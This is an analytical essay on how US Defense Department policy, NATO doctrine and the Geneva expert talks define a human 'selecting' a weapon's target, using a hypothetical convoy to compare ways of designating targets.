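# What it means for a human to select a weapon's target

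## What "selecting a target" leaves undefined

An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. To engage a target is to attack it with force. Wood points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026) that the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all use some version of this definition. It covers the automatic guns that navies have used against incoming missiles for decades, and would also cover the robots of science fiction.

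Most of the difficulty lies in the word "select". In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari found no authoritative or generally accepted account of what selecting a target involves. United States policy nevertheless relies on the word. It classes a weapon as semi-autonomous, and exempts it from a special review by senior officials, if its makers intend it to engage only targets that a human operator has selected.

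In April 2015, as governments gathered in Geneva for their second meeting on such weapons, the physicist Mark Gubrud (2015) asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* what that operator must do. Does selection consist of a commander making a decision, an operator giving commands to a weapon, or a machine reporting that it has found targets and getting a "Go"? Does a person specify the target by name, type, location, physical description, allegiance, behaviour or urgency? And if a weapon finds several targets but can attack only some of them, how does it choose which to attack?

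Detecting, identifying, selecting and engaging a target tend to be conflated. A sensor detects an object when it registers that something is there, such as a warm spot against cold ground. Identifying the object means establishing what it is (a tank) or, more demandingly, which one it is (the tank that left a certain depot this morning). Selecting it means choosing to attack it rather than attack something else or hold fire. Engaging it means carrying out the attack.

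Sari observes that, in ordinary usage, selecting requires a set of candidates, some criteria for telling them apart and a decision. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, uses the verb narrowly in an article about choosing between several things that an attacker has already identified as military objectives. Military staffs use "target selection" more widely, for the whole process of narrowing a large pool of candidates to a few approved targets, which makes identification part of selection. Someone who claims that a human selected the target could mean it in either sense.

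### Who does the selecting

Selecting a target could mean a commander's decision, which may be made days before anyone readies a weapon. It could also mean an operator's command, given at a console by entering coordinates or marking a vehicle on a screen. Sometimes the operator enters coordinates for a building that a commander chose. But an operator acting under general orders may both choose and attack a vehicle that the commander doesn't know about.

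The "Go" is harder to classify. *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, by the roboticist Noel Sharkey (2018), ranks weapons by how much is left to the human. At the first level, a human deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a program lists targets and a human chooses from them. At the third, a program selects the target and a human must approve before the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopted this scale with slight changes. At their fourth level, a program selects and engages targets while a human supervises and can abort.

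Sharkey describes the third of these levels as one where the program selects the target and the human approves it. Another reader could say that the operator selects the target, since no attack follows without the operator's consent. Gubrud thought such consent worth little, arguing that engineers could easily modify a weapon that needs only a "Go" so that it no longer needs one. He also argued that control is not meaningful if operators merely approve what a machine has decided. His argument is more about the value of approval than the meaning of "selects", and approval can range from an analyst spending an afternoon comparing five candidates to a person having ten seconds to respond to one box on a screen. The word "selected" covers both cases unless a rule states how much choosing the human must do.

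### Selection as a series of filters

Armed forces that plan attacks in advance treat selection as a process rather than a single act. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out a six-phase cycle, which Sari describes as a series of filters, each leaving fewer candidates.

The North Atlantic Council, NATO's political governing body, makes the broadest selection by approving target sets, which are groups such as air defences or military supplies. In the first phase, the commander of the joint force turns political direction into military objectives and picks the approved sets relevant to them. At this point, it is possible that nobody has a particular radar or depot in mind.

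Analysts identify specific potential targets in the second phase, target development. They study the enemy as a system, asking, for instance, what its air defence depends on and which losses would cripple it. They record the identification, location, function, significance and description of each entity of interest, and those that meet the standard go onto a list of candidates. Intelligence staff check the accuracy of the information, and a board then considers whether each target serves the commander's objectives and whether attacking it would comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Some candidates pass, some pass with restrictions on when or how forces may attack them, and others go on a no-strike list.

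The third phase matches the remaining targets to weapons and estimates the likely harm to civilians. In the fourth, the commander approves a ranked list of targets, which goes to the air, land and sea components as an order. The attack comes in the fifth phase. Just before striking, the attackers must carry out positive identification, which means satisfying themselves that what they are about to strike is the approved target. They may do this by eye, by electronic signals or by biometric data. NATO's definition of positive identification has two parts, function and location. The sixth phase assesses the results and feeds them into the next round.

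This is deliberate targeting, which deals with known targets that planners have had time to work through the phases. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or are located, too late for that. Staff apply the same kinds of criteria to them, but faster and less formally, usually within the current 24 hours. The two methods overlap. For an "on-call" target, planners prepare the attack deliberately and then wait for someone to find the target. When events move too fast for either method, NATO uses the term combat engagement, and Sari notes that the people carrying out the attack then make the whole choice.

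Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar, attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than fifty practitioners. Her paper *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018) argued that staff consider target selection in several phases of the targeting cycle, and that selection need not be directly connected with the use of a weapon. Public debate about autonomous weapons concentrates on the fifth phase, when something is fired, but analysts, lawyers and boards have already done much of the selecting in the second phase. Studying a single target system can take many months and should preferably begin in peacetime. Ekelhof gives an estimate that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting. She therefore wanted the discussion to move from autonomous weapons to autonomous targeting, meaning the use of autonomous technology anywhere in the process.

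This is convincing for a bridge or a headquarters. It is less convincing for a rocket launcher that appears at noon and is gone by one o'clock, and Ekelhof left out weapons used in self-defence because their use doesn't follow an elaborate targeting process. Her account also fits best when the weapon receives a specific target from the approved list. If it receives a description of a type of target instead, the weapon itself applies some of the last filters. Sari points out that a match with the description then serves as both validation and approval.

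### One thing, or anything of a kind

An individual target is one particular person or object. A target class is everything of one kind, such as any radar of a given model. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) illustrates individual targets with the Wren, a German torpedo from the Second World War. A submarine crew found an enemy ship and fired at it. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a propeller. The paper illustrates target classes with the loitering munition, which flies a search pattern over a broad area looking for, say, enemy tanks. The person who launches it knows what kind of thing it will hit but not which one.

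These cases differ less in the weapon's sensor than in how people use it. The Wren homed on propeller noise, and it hit the intended ship because the crew aimed it there. Scharre and Horowitz describe a modern equivalent, the air-to-air missile that locks on after launch. It carries no data about the particular aircraft the pilot wants to destroy. It flies to a point, switches on its seeker and searches for anything that meets its parameters, so the pilot has to time and place the shot to have only the intended aircraft in view. Sari notes that if the pilot could let the same seeker search a wide area, it might acquire any member of the class. Whether a human has selected an individual target can therefore depend on how large an area the weapon searches, and the usual definitions don't specify how large that area can be.

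A weapon that searches for a class of target needs a target profile, the stored set of sensor features that it treats as indicating a target. *Target profiles* (2019), by the British non-profit Article 36, offered these profiles as a possible basis for rules. Such rules would shift attention from the person who selects to what the machine is looking for.

Even "one target" can vary widely in size. A Pentagon manual that Aftergood (2016) described in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* sorts targets into facilities, individuals, virtual entities, equipment and organisations. The chief accountant of a terrorist group can be a target, and so can a motorised infantry brigade, which is a single entry on a target list but contains thousands of people. The manual does not treat the enemy as a whole as a target. A terrorist network is the adversary, while a front company that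 ships arms for it would be a target.

The Additional Protocol leaves less room for interpretation on this point. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that what they attack is a military objective, and Sari reads this duty as applying to the specific person or object. Even if mobile rocket launchers are undoubtedly military objectives, that does not establish that the vehicle a sensor has just found is a launcher and not a lorry.

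### A convoy under six designations

A designation is how someone specifies a target to an operator or a weapon. An invented case shows how far designations can diverge. A commander approves an attack on the car of an enemy general, who is travelling in a convoy. The first vehicle is an armoured carrier. The second is the general's car, a dark green off-roader with two roof aerials. The third, which carries staff officers, is an off-roader of the same model and colour but with one aerial. The fourth and last is a fuel lorry. Intelligence officers expect the general's car to be on a short bridge at noon.

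The road forks before the bridge. The general's car turns off alone down a farm track, and the rest keep to the main road. A country vet then pulls out of a side road and falls in behind the carrier. The vet's car is the same model as the general's and is also dark green with two aerials. At noon it is the only vehicle on the bridge.

| Designation | Instruction | What it matches after the split |
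|---|---|---|
| Name | The car carrying this general | The general's car |
| Type | Any off-roader of this model | The general's car, the staff car and the vet's car |
| Location | The vehicle on the bridge at noon | The vet's car |
| Description | A dark green off-roader with two roof aerials | The general's car and the vet's car |
| Behaviour | Any vehicle following an armoured carrier in file | The staff car, the fuel lorry and the vet's car |
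| Allegiance | Any vehicle of the enemy's forces | The general's car, the staff car, the carrier and the lorry |

Before the fork, the name, the location and the description all identify the same car. After it, only the name identifies that car and nothing else. The description also fits something else, and the location identifies only a civilian, the vet. A weapon that simply flies to coordinates would follow its instructions and hit the vet.

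Sensors cannot detect a name, so somebody has to translate it into something observable, such as a face, a telephone signal, or a car that a drone has watched since the general got in. If the general had changed cars at the fork, the drone would now be following only his driver. An observer must also infer a vehicle's allegiance from its markings, the vehicles around it or its conduct. Wood notes that both Russia and Ukraine, short of equipment, have used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and assault troops, so a civilian model driving among military ones could belong to either side.

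Positive identification could save the vet if whoever makes the check knows what distinguishes the general's car and looks for it in time. A weapon out of contact has only its sensor data. Gubrud compared it to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see shadows and take them for the things themselves. The commander's intended target, the image the weapon aims at and the person it kills may all be different. The onboard computer scores how well the image matches its stored data, and the weapon attacks if the score exceeds a threshold. Designers can set the threshold high, but if they required certainty, the weapon would never attack.

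A separate difficulty is prioritisation, which means ranking targets when a force or a weapon cannot strike them all. Suppose the weapon has one warhead, is set to attack one type of target and searches only the main road. The staff car and the vet's car both match. The weapon might attack the first one it meets, the nearer one or the one with the higher score, and a clean civilian car could easily score above a muddy military one. A commander's staff rank targets by the aims of the campaign, but a weapon ranks them by whatever rule its designers gave it, which the operator may not know. Urgency, the last item on Gubrud's list of ways to specify a target, fits better under prioritisation than designation, since it can determine which car to attack first but not which car is the general's.

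## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

In November 2012 the United States became, according to Human Rights Watch, the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons. The policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), is better known as Directive 3000.09. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it. The department reissued it in 2017 without changing its substance, then revised it in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), with the same number. The directive binds only that department, so it doesn't cover the CIA's armed drones. It also excludes mines, unguided munitions and weapons that an operator steers by hand all the way to the target.

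### What depends on the label

The directive divides weapons by who selects the target. It defines autonomous weapons in the usual way, and semi-autonomous weapons as those intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The label determines who must approve the weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the armed forces field it, senior officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the way the weapon selects and engages targets accounts for risks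 to anything that is not a target.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles, if they attack equipment and not people, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

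The directive therefore doesn't ban weapons classed as autonomous. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that officials and commentators often cite a "human in the loop" requirement that the policy does not contain. Weapons of both kinds must go through testing and legal review, and both must allow appropriate levels of human judgment, a phrase the department has never defined. The senior review has been rare, and may never have happened. According to Human Rights Watch, a department spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet had to undergo it, and an official declined in January 2023 to discuss individual weapons.

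Whether a weapon is labelled autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on its intended use as well as on what it can do. Noah Tan (July 2026), in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission while an operator supervises, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each attack. The armed forces reportedly use this potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. Since 2023, however, a weapon has needed the review if the department intends it to function autonomously in any of its modes, unless another exemption applies. If the department planned to use the supervised mode for attack, the Altius would need senior approval even if no crew ever switched that mode on.

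### From "determination" to "identification"

The department kept most of its definitions in 2023, with small changes of wording.

| Term | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator" | The same, without the word "human" |
| Semi-autonomous weapon | Intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups "selected by a human operator" | The same, without the word "human" |
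| Operator | "A person who operates a weapon system" | "A person who operates a platform or weapon system" |
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target, or a particular group of them, "is to be engaged" | The "identification" of a target, or a particular group of them, "for engagement" |
| Specific target group | No definition | "A discrete group of potential targets", which cannot be a general class or a specific type |
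| Unintended engagement | Force that damages persons or objects that "human operators" did not intend as targets | Force against persons or objects that "commanders or operators" did not intend as targets |

Removing "human" makes no difference, because an operator is by definition a person, but the new wording for target selection might. Under the old wording, selecting a target meant determining that it was to be engaged, which is a decision to attack. The new wording refers to identifying a target "for engagement". Identifying a target can mean choosing it, as a company identifies a candidate for a job, or recognizing what it is. If the drafters meant choosing, the two versions are nearly equivalent, because "for engagement" implies a decision. If they meant recognizing, software that classified a vehicle as an enemy tank and passed it to a gun would have selected it.

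The rest of the 2023 glossary supports reading "select" as "pick out". It lets a semi-autonomous weapon automate "identifying potential targets" as long as the operator keeps control of "the decision to select" them. That would make no sense if identifying and selecting were the same. The difference must lie in the words "potential" and "for engagement". The weapon may identify a tank as a possible target, and the operator identifies it as one to attack.

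The change from "determination" in 2012 to "identification" in 2023 affects who can count as the selector. If an operator enters the coordinates of a building that a commander chose last week, the commander made the determination in the 2012 sense, although the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon requires the operator to select. In the 2023 sense, the operator arguably does select, by identifying the building to the weapon. If an operator instead presses "Go" when software highlights a vehicle, the operator has determined that the weapon is to attack, which was enough in 2012. Under the 2023 wording, a critic could argue that the software identified the target and the operator only consented. A defender could reply that nobody has identified a vehicle for engagement until the operator consents. The new wording makes it easier to count data entry as selection and harder to count approval,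 though the drafters may have intended neither.

The department does not appear to have explained the change in public. Human Rights Watch compared the two versions and reported an official's reasons for several other revisions, such as replacing "shall" with "will" to follow a style guide and removing some references to "control" because people had asked how it differed from judgment. The comparison does not discuss target selection. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, annotated the new directive but commented only on the changes he thought most significant, and the glossary he reproduced lacks the entry for target selection. One possible reason for the change is that the term also has to cover selection by machines. The directive's scope includes guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", and people speak more readily of a machine identifying something than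 determining that force should be used.

### Which groups count

The 2012 text allowed an operator to select "specific target groups" without defining them. Someone could have argued that all tanks of one model formed such a group, and that a weapon searching for them was therefore semi-autonomous. The 2023 definition rules this out by requiring a discrete group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", a particular flight of aircraft or a particular flotilla. Neither a general class of targets nor a specific type, such as a particular model of tank, qualifies. Scharre called this the most significant clarification in the directive, because it concerns how much autonomy a weapon can have and still count as semi-autonomous.

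Gubrud asked whether an operator may specify a target by type. Under the directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may not. An operator who sets a weapon to attack any radar of a given model has not selected a target in the directive's sense, so the weapon is autonomous. The department may still develop and use it if the senior officials approve.

The glossary does not deal with the other designations directly. It requires the operator to select an individual target or a discrete group, but does not specify how. A name is enough if it picks out one person or vehicle, and coordinates presumably are too. Neither guarantees that the weapon hits what the operator had in mind. In the convoy example, the vehicle on the bridge at noon was the vet's car, not the one the operator meant.

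A description is harder to classify because the number of things it fits can change. "A dark green off-roader with two roof aerials" at first fitted only the general's car, but later fitted the vet's car too. The glossary does not make clear whether an operator who gave that description selected one car, selected both or specified a type.

Describing targets by behaviour or allegiance usually defines a class, as in "any vehicle following an armoured carrier" or "any enemy vehicle". Tan infers that designations as broad as any armoured vehicle or any hostile soldier would not be specific enough. That is the natural reading, although the only excluded types the glossary gives as examples are models of tank and aircraft. The definition describes all three acceptable groups as "enemy" groups but does not specify whether the operator or the weapon must establish that they are.

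### What a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself

A semi-autonomous weapon can automate nearly everything around target selection. The glossary's open-ended list includes acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to operators, "prioritizing selected targets", timing the shot and guiding the weapon in its final approach. Cueing means drawing an operator's attention to a potential target, for instance by putting a box around it on a screen.

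A hypothetical gun turret guards a road. Its software spots six vehicles, classifies four as enemy tanks and highlights them. An operator marks three of the four for attack. The software then ranks the three, waits until the first is in the open, fires and turns to the next. The turret is semi-autonomous because it fires only at targets the operator has marked, even though marking them is all the operator does.

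The phrase "prioritizing selected targets" partly answers Gubrud's question about a weapon that can attack only some of what it finds. The weapon may choose among targets that an operator has already selected, and the directive contains no rule on how to rank them. If the turret has one shell left, its software may choose which of the three tanks to destroy. The same seems to apply to a specific target group, so that an operator who selects a formation of ten tanks for a missile with one warhead can leave the choice among the ten to the missile.

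Gubrud read the directive as also allowing a weapon to prioritise potential targets before anyone has selected them. The glossary doesn't list this function, but its list is open-ended and so doesn't exclude it. Prioritising would give the software more influence over selection, since an operator in a hurry may consider only the first few targets in the ranking.

The glossary treats missiles that lock on after launch separately. Such a missile finds its target only in flight, with nobody watching. It counts as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its "acquisition basket" (the region where it can pick up a target) are those the operator selected.

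This rule sets no minimum probability. A crew could do everything possible to isolate the intended ship in a busy strait and still leave a substantial chance that the missile homes in on another. Meeting the rule also depends on the crew, so the same missile would not meet it if they fired without a known target. Scharre and Horowitz argued that nobody would have reason to use a homing missile in that way. Their example was the HARM, an American missile that homes in on enemy radars. It has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. If no radar is in view when the seeker switches on, the missile will probably run out of fuel and fail.

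That argument is good for short-lived missiles but weaker for those that can fly longer and search more widely. The 2012 directive already required weapons to complete an engagement within a period consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. In 2023 the Department of Defense added a similar geographic limit. It gave no figure for either limit, so both depend on what the commander and operator intended.

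### Tanks that scatter before the drones arrive

Tan argues that the directive leaves unclear how tightly bound a specific target group must be. In his example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to seek cover. Tan thinks it is unclear whether the swarm may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. He says this would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice.

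The formation was a specific target group when the operator selected it. The definition requires the group to be discrete, but not to stay together. A semi-autonomous weapon may engage targets that "have been selected by an operator", and a tank is still selected after it drives into a wood. If a reconnaissance drone has kept every tank in view, it can pass their positions to the swarm, which then attacks the tanks that the operator chose. Tracking is one of the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may automate.

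If nobody has kept the tanks in view, the swarm will most likely use a target profile to recognise that model of tank, and will attack whatever fits the profile within the search area. But a model of tank is a specific type of target. The glossary excludes types and makes no exception for small areas, so on this reading the search makes the swarm an autonomous weapon.

The paragraph on missiles that lock on after launch gives the brigade a counter-argument. If its intelligence officers are confident that there are no other tanks within ten kilometres, any tank the drones find there is almost certainly from the formation. The brigade could then claim to have done what a fighter pilot does when arranging a shot so that only the intended aircraft are in view. The comparison is imperfect because the pilot has to predict only what will be in front of the seeker when it switches on. Drones that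 search a wood for half an hour keep moving their acquisition basket over new ground, and tanks from another unit could drive in meanwhile. A longer or wider search makes the swarm less like the missile that the glossary describes.

Tan is right that the definition sets no limit on a group's size or spread, or on how long a selection lasts. But the question his example raises is less open than he suggests, because the answer depends mostly on how the drones recognise the tanks. The question also arises earlier than he suggests, because tank crews can be expected to scatter under threat and the drones' developers would have to decide in advance how the swarm responds. If they intend the swarm to search by type, it has an autonomous mode and needs the senior review before any brigade receives it.

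The developers could instead have the drones report that the formation has dispersed and wait for an operator to mark individual tanks. That would keep the swarm semi-autonomous and fit the directive's general rule that a weapon must stop or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the intended constraints.

Enemy jamming might prevent the drones from reporting back. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive explicitly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from selecting and engaging new targets by itself if it lost contact. The 2023 directive omits that sentence, though the rule on autonomous modes may have the same effect. Writing in the online journal Just Security, Scharre counted as semi-autonomous a weapon that loses its link and then attacks only fixed targets that a human selected beforehand. Unlike a tank that has scattered,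 a fixed target is still where the operator last saw it.

### The dispute over homing missiles

Long before the 2023 revision, Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz debated with Gubrud whether a homing missile selects its own target. *Are “precision-guided munitions” really “killer robots”?* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2014), published in November 2014, directed readers to the pair's article in *Politico*, and Gubrud published a reply the next month. In February 2015, Scharre and Horowitz proposed rewording the directive's definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon would be one intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that "a human has decided are to be engaged". An autonomous weapon would select and engage targets when no human had decided to engage those specific targets.

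They gave two reasons. First, they saw a significant difference between firing a missile at a chosen ship and sending a weapon to find any ship. Some critics had argued that a missile with a seeker "selects" whatever it homes on. On that view, autonomous weapons had existed for about seventy years and the discussion was "a lot of fuss for nothing". Their second reason was to reserve the word "decision" for people, since applying it to weapons raised "murky issues of machine intelligence and free will". As an alternative, they suggested dropping "autonomous" and speaking of self-targeted and human-targeted weapons.

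Gubrud replied that the rewording differed little from the original and clarified very little. He had a point, because the 2012 glossary already defined selection as the determination that a target "is to be engaged", and the proposal mostly moved those words into the definition of the weapon. He added that if a human only has to nominate the target, even the robot assassin in the film *The Terminator* might count as semi-autonomous, as long as a person gave its orders. When a human only names the target, the machine still has to find and recognise that person and choose when and how to attack.

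Gubrud also rejected the idea that only people make decisions. A missile approaching an unknown ship has to use imperfect data to classify it as the target or something else, and engineers would ordinarily call that a decision. The Pentagon nevertheless classed the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can pick out one ship from several, as semi-autonomous. Gubrud agreed with the scholar Heather Roff that the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons was "a distinction without a difference".

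His alternative, "autonomy without mystery", was to call a system autonomous whenever it operates without further human intervention. By this definition, a missile that is out of contact is autonomous even if it hits the ship its crew intended, and hitting that ship shows only that it has not malfunctioned. The advantage of this test over the directive's is that an inspector can establish whether a weapon needs human input after launch without knowing what its crew intended. Its disadvantage is that it puts a torpedo fired at one ship in the same category as a drone that hunts for any radar.

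Gubrud accepted that governments could not ban everything his test covered, so he proposed different rules for different weapons. A treaty could leave out missiles that fly to geographic coordinates, and permit automated defences against incoming munitions if the defences had human supervision and limited range. For weapons that automate most steps but still need a human, an accountable operator would have to act deliberately at each decision to proceed, including when choosing between possible targets or judging that sensor data showed a target someone had already selected. An encrypted record would let others check that the operator had done so.

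He wanted an outright ban on autonomous weapons that search for their targets. In particular, the ban would cover weapons that seek "generic target classes", whether defined by physical characteristics, behaviour or belligerent status, and weapons that prioritise targets according to the situation.

Despite their argument over the word "autonomous", both sides distinguished a weapon that seeks a class of targets from one that someone sends against a particular target. Gubrud would ban the first kind, while the directive would have officials review it. The 2023 definition of a specific target group draws much the same distinction. The two sides still disagreed about the moment when the machine matches what it senses to what someone chose. Scharre and Horowitz treated this as carrying out a human decision, and Gubrud as a further decision that people ought to make or at least control.

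Scharre and Horowitz's wording never entered the directive. CNAS (2015), the Washington think tank that had published their paper, still described the subject of the talks in Geneva as "the decision that specific targets are to be engaged" in a presentation there on 13 April 2015, the day after Gubrud's article appeared. According to Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. But in 2023 the definition of target selection moved further from a decision.

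### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another revision of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration now calls the defence secretary, 90 days to issue the update and required a review of the directive every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the 2023 text seems to be the latest public one.

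The memorandum contains little guidance on what the update should change. It calls for the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but doesn't define target selection or an autonomous weapon. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An operator could have that ability without choosing any targets. Controllability is closer to the last level of the scale that Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted from Sharkey, where a human supervises and can abort.

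Tan would keep the existing definitions and add detail, particularly on the limits of a specific target group. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want a larger change. They argue that people still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or missile that delivers the force, even though the choice of target increasingly happens in software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to many drones. They would count such software as an autonomous weapon itself if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

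It is unclear whether the 2023 directive already covers that software. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and leaves the definition of "weapon system" to a separate military dictionary. Scharre and Horowitz used the term broadly, to include sensors, communications links and the targeting process as well as the munition. On that view, software that directs drones is part of the weapon system. A decision-support system that only proposes targets to people fits that definition less easily, because it applies no force itself.

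Bondar and Mande's definition would still depend on the meaning of "select". So does a Pentagon official's assurance to reporters who asked about a revised targeting doctrine in June 2026. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the official said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". A program that draws up a list of targets for a commander does not select them if selecting means deciding to attack, but it might if selecting means identifying targets for engagement, as the 2023 glossary defines it.

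## The Geneva expert group's definition

The governments that met in Geneva in April 2015 were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as landmines and booby-traps. They have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014, first at informal meetings and later in a Group of Governmental Experts. The group works by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block a text. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) called for talks in a forum where no single party could block a text, and pointed to interest in the subject at the UN General Assembly.

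In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to agree on elements that an instrument could contain, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. The text opens by defining a lethal autonomous weapon, and the group calls this definition a "characterization". Delegates spent two years arguing over whether the definition should include "identify".

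### How much "selecting" covers

The argument comes from two readings of "select" that predate the rolling text. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) favoured the wider one. In 2014 it listed acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking a target as separate functions. By April 2015, as Sari recounts, it had combined most of these, so that to select a target meant to "search for or detect, identify, track" it. On this reading, selection begins when the weapon starts searching and includes everything up to the attack.

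Britain offered a narrow reading in 2018. It told the group that a system such as Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles, can detect a target using parameters set by its controller but cannot both detect and select one by its own reasoning. Britain thought automating detection was unobjectionable, but that automating selection might not be.

The British reading is hard to apply because every program that recognises targets either follows parameters that somebody set or learned from examples that somebody chose. If that means a weapon isn't selecting, then probably no existing weapon selects anything, and a definition that relies on the word "select" covers only machines that nobody has made. The ICRC's reading may be too broad. A missile looking for the one ship its crew fired at also searches, detects and tracks, so it could count as selecting a target that people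 had already chosen.

### "And" or "or"

In 2019 the group agreed that autonomy in "the identification, selection or engagement of a target" was an essential characteristic of these weapons. The July 2024 draft used the more common phrase "select and engage". An August version covered systems that can identify, select and engage a target "or support the accomplishment of these tasks", which might have included decision-support systems. In November 2024 the chair dropped the support clause and tried "identify and/or select, and engage".

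The table applies the verbs alone to four systems, leaving aside the rest of each text.

| System | 2019: identify, select **or** engage | November 2024: identify **and/or** select, **and** engage | June 2026: identify, select, **and** engage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone that searches an area for any radar of one model and attacks it | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A gun that recognises tanks and fires at each one an operator approves | Covered | Covered | Not covered, if approving counts as selecting |
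| A missile that flies to coordinates an operator entered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Software that proposes targets but applies no force | Covered, if it counts as a weapon system | Not covered | Not covered |

Delegations that wanted "and/or" were worried about loopholes. Under a plain "and", the definition excludes a weapon if a human performs just one of the three functions, even if that human approves whatever the machine proposes. Delegations that wanted "and" feared that the group would end up restricting weapons that armed forces already use lawfully.

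In May 2025 the chair removed "identify" and returned to "select and engage", explaining that "select" covers both steps because selecting a target normally requires identifying it. Many delegations supported this. Others insisted that identification and selection were distinct phases of targeting, and worried that the shorter wording would blur the line between autonomous weapons and other weapons.

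The word "identify" was itself unclear. Sari counts at least five meanings in the group's debates:

- detecting that an object is there
- matching it to a target profile
- confirming that it is the particular target the weapon was sent to strike
- drawing up the profile before launch
- judging that the object is a military objective in law

The definition joins its verbs with "and", so a weapon must identify targets to fall within it. If identifying only means detecting, almost any weapon with a sensor does it. If it means making a legal judgment, a drone that compares radar signals with a stored library arguably doesn't identify anything and so falls outside the definition, even though nobody chose the radar it destroys.

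In September 2025 the ICRC reversed its position and proposed restoring "identify", defined as scanning an environment for potential targets and matching a person or object against a target profile prepared in advance. That definition would have settled the matter in favour of the second meaning. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, restored the verb but left out the definition. The June 2026 version kept all three verbs, describing weapons and other components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening.

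In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari argued that neither identifying nor selecting is a single act that belongs wholly to a person or wholly to a machine. People choose the type of target, build the profile and decide how close a match must be, and the weapon then finds a particular object that fits. He would therefore go back to a definition with two verbs, let "select" cover the whole process, and ask which parts of it the machine performs. He thinks this would also stop governments from using a token human contribution to escape the definition.

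The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the second is less so. The definition also requires that the weapon act without human intervention, and an operator who presses "Go" after two seconds has intervened. A broad reading of "select" shows that the machine did most of the selecting, but it doesn't establish how much an operator must do before the weapon stops being autonomous.

### The exception in subparagraph 1A

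Restoring "identify" created a difficulty, because people always do some of the identifying in advance. A government could argue that its drone didn't identify targets without human intervention because its engineers had built the target profile. The December 2025 text added subparagraph 1A to address this. Under its first sentence in the June 2026 version, a weapon can still be autonomous even if a human has determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof".

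A second sentence, which dates from March 2026, narrows the definition. Some delegations had warned that the definition might cover homing missiles and other "fire-and-forget" weapons. The June version excludes a system when the people who plan, order or carry out the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets". This exclusion is roughly equivalent to the semi-autonomous category in United States policy, but the American definition requires an operator to select the targets, whereas the Geneva text also allows a planner or commander to do so.

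The phrase "group of targets" was ambiguous. If "specific" applies only to "target", an operator who tells a drone to attack every radar of a given model has determined a group, and the drone is no longer an autonomous weapon. That would contradict the first sentence, under which a weapon can still be autonomous when its set of targets is defined by their characteristics. The better reading is that the group must be specific too. Still, under the June wording, one government could call the radars a "set" and another could call them a "group".

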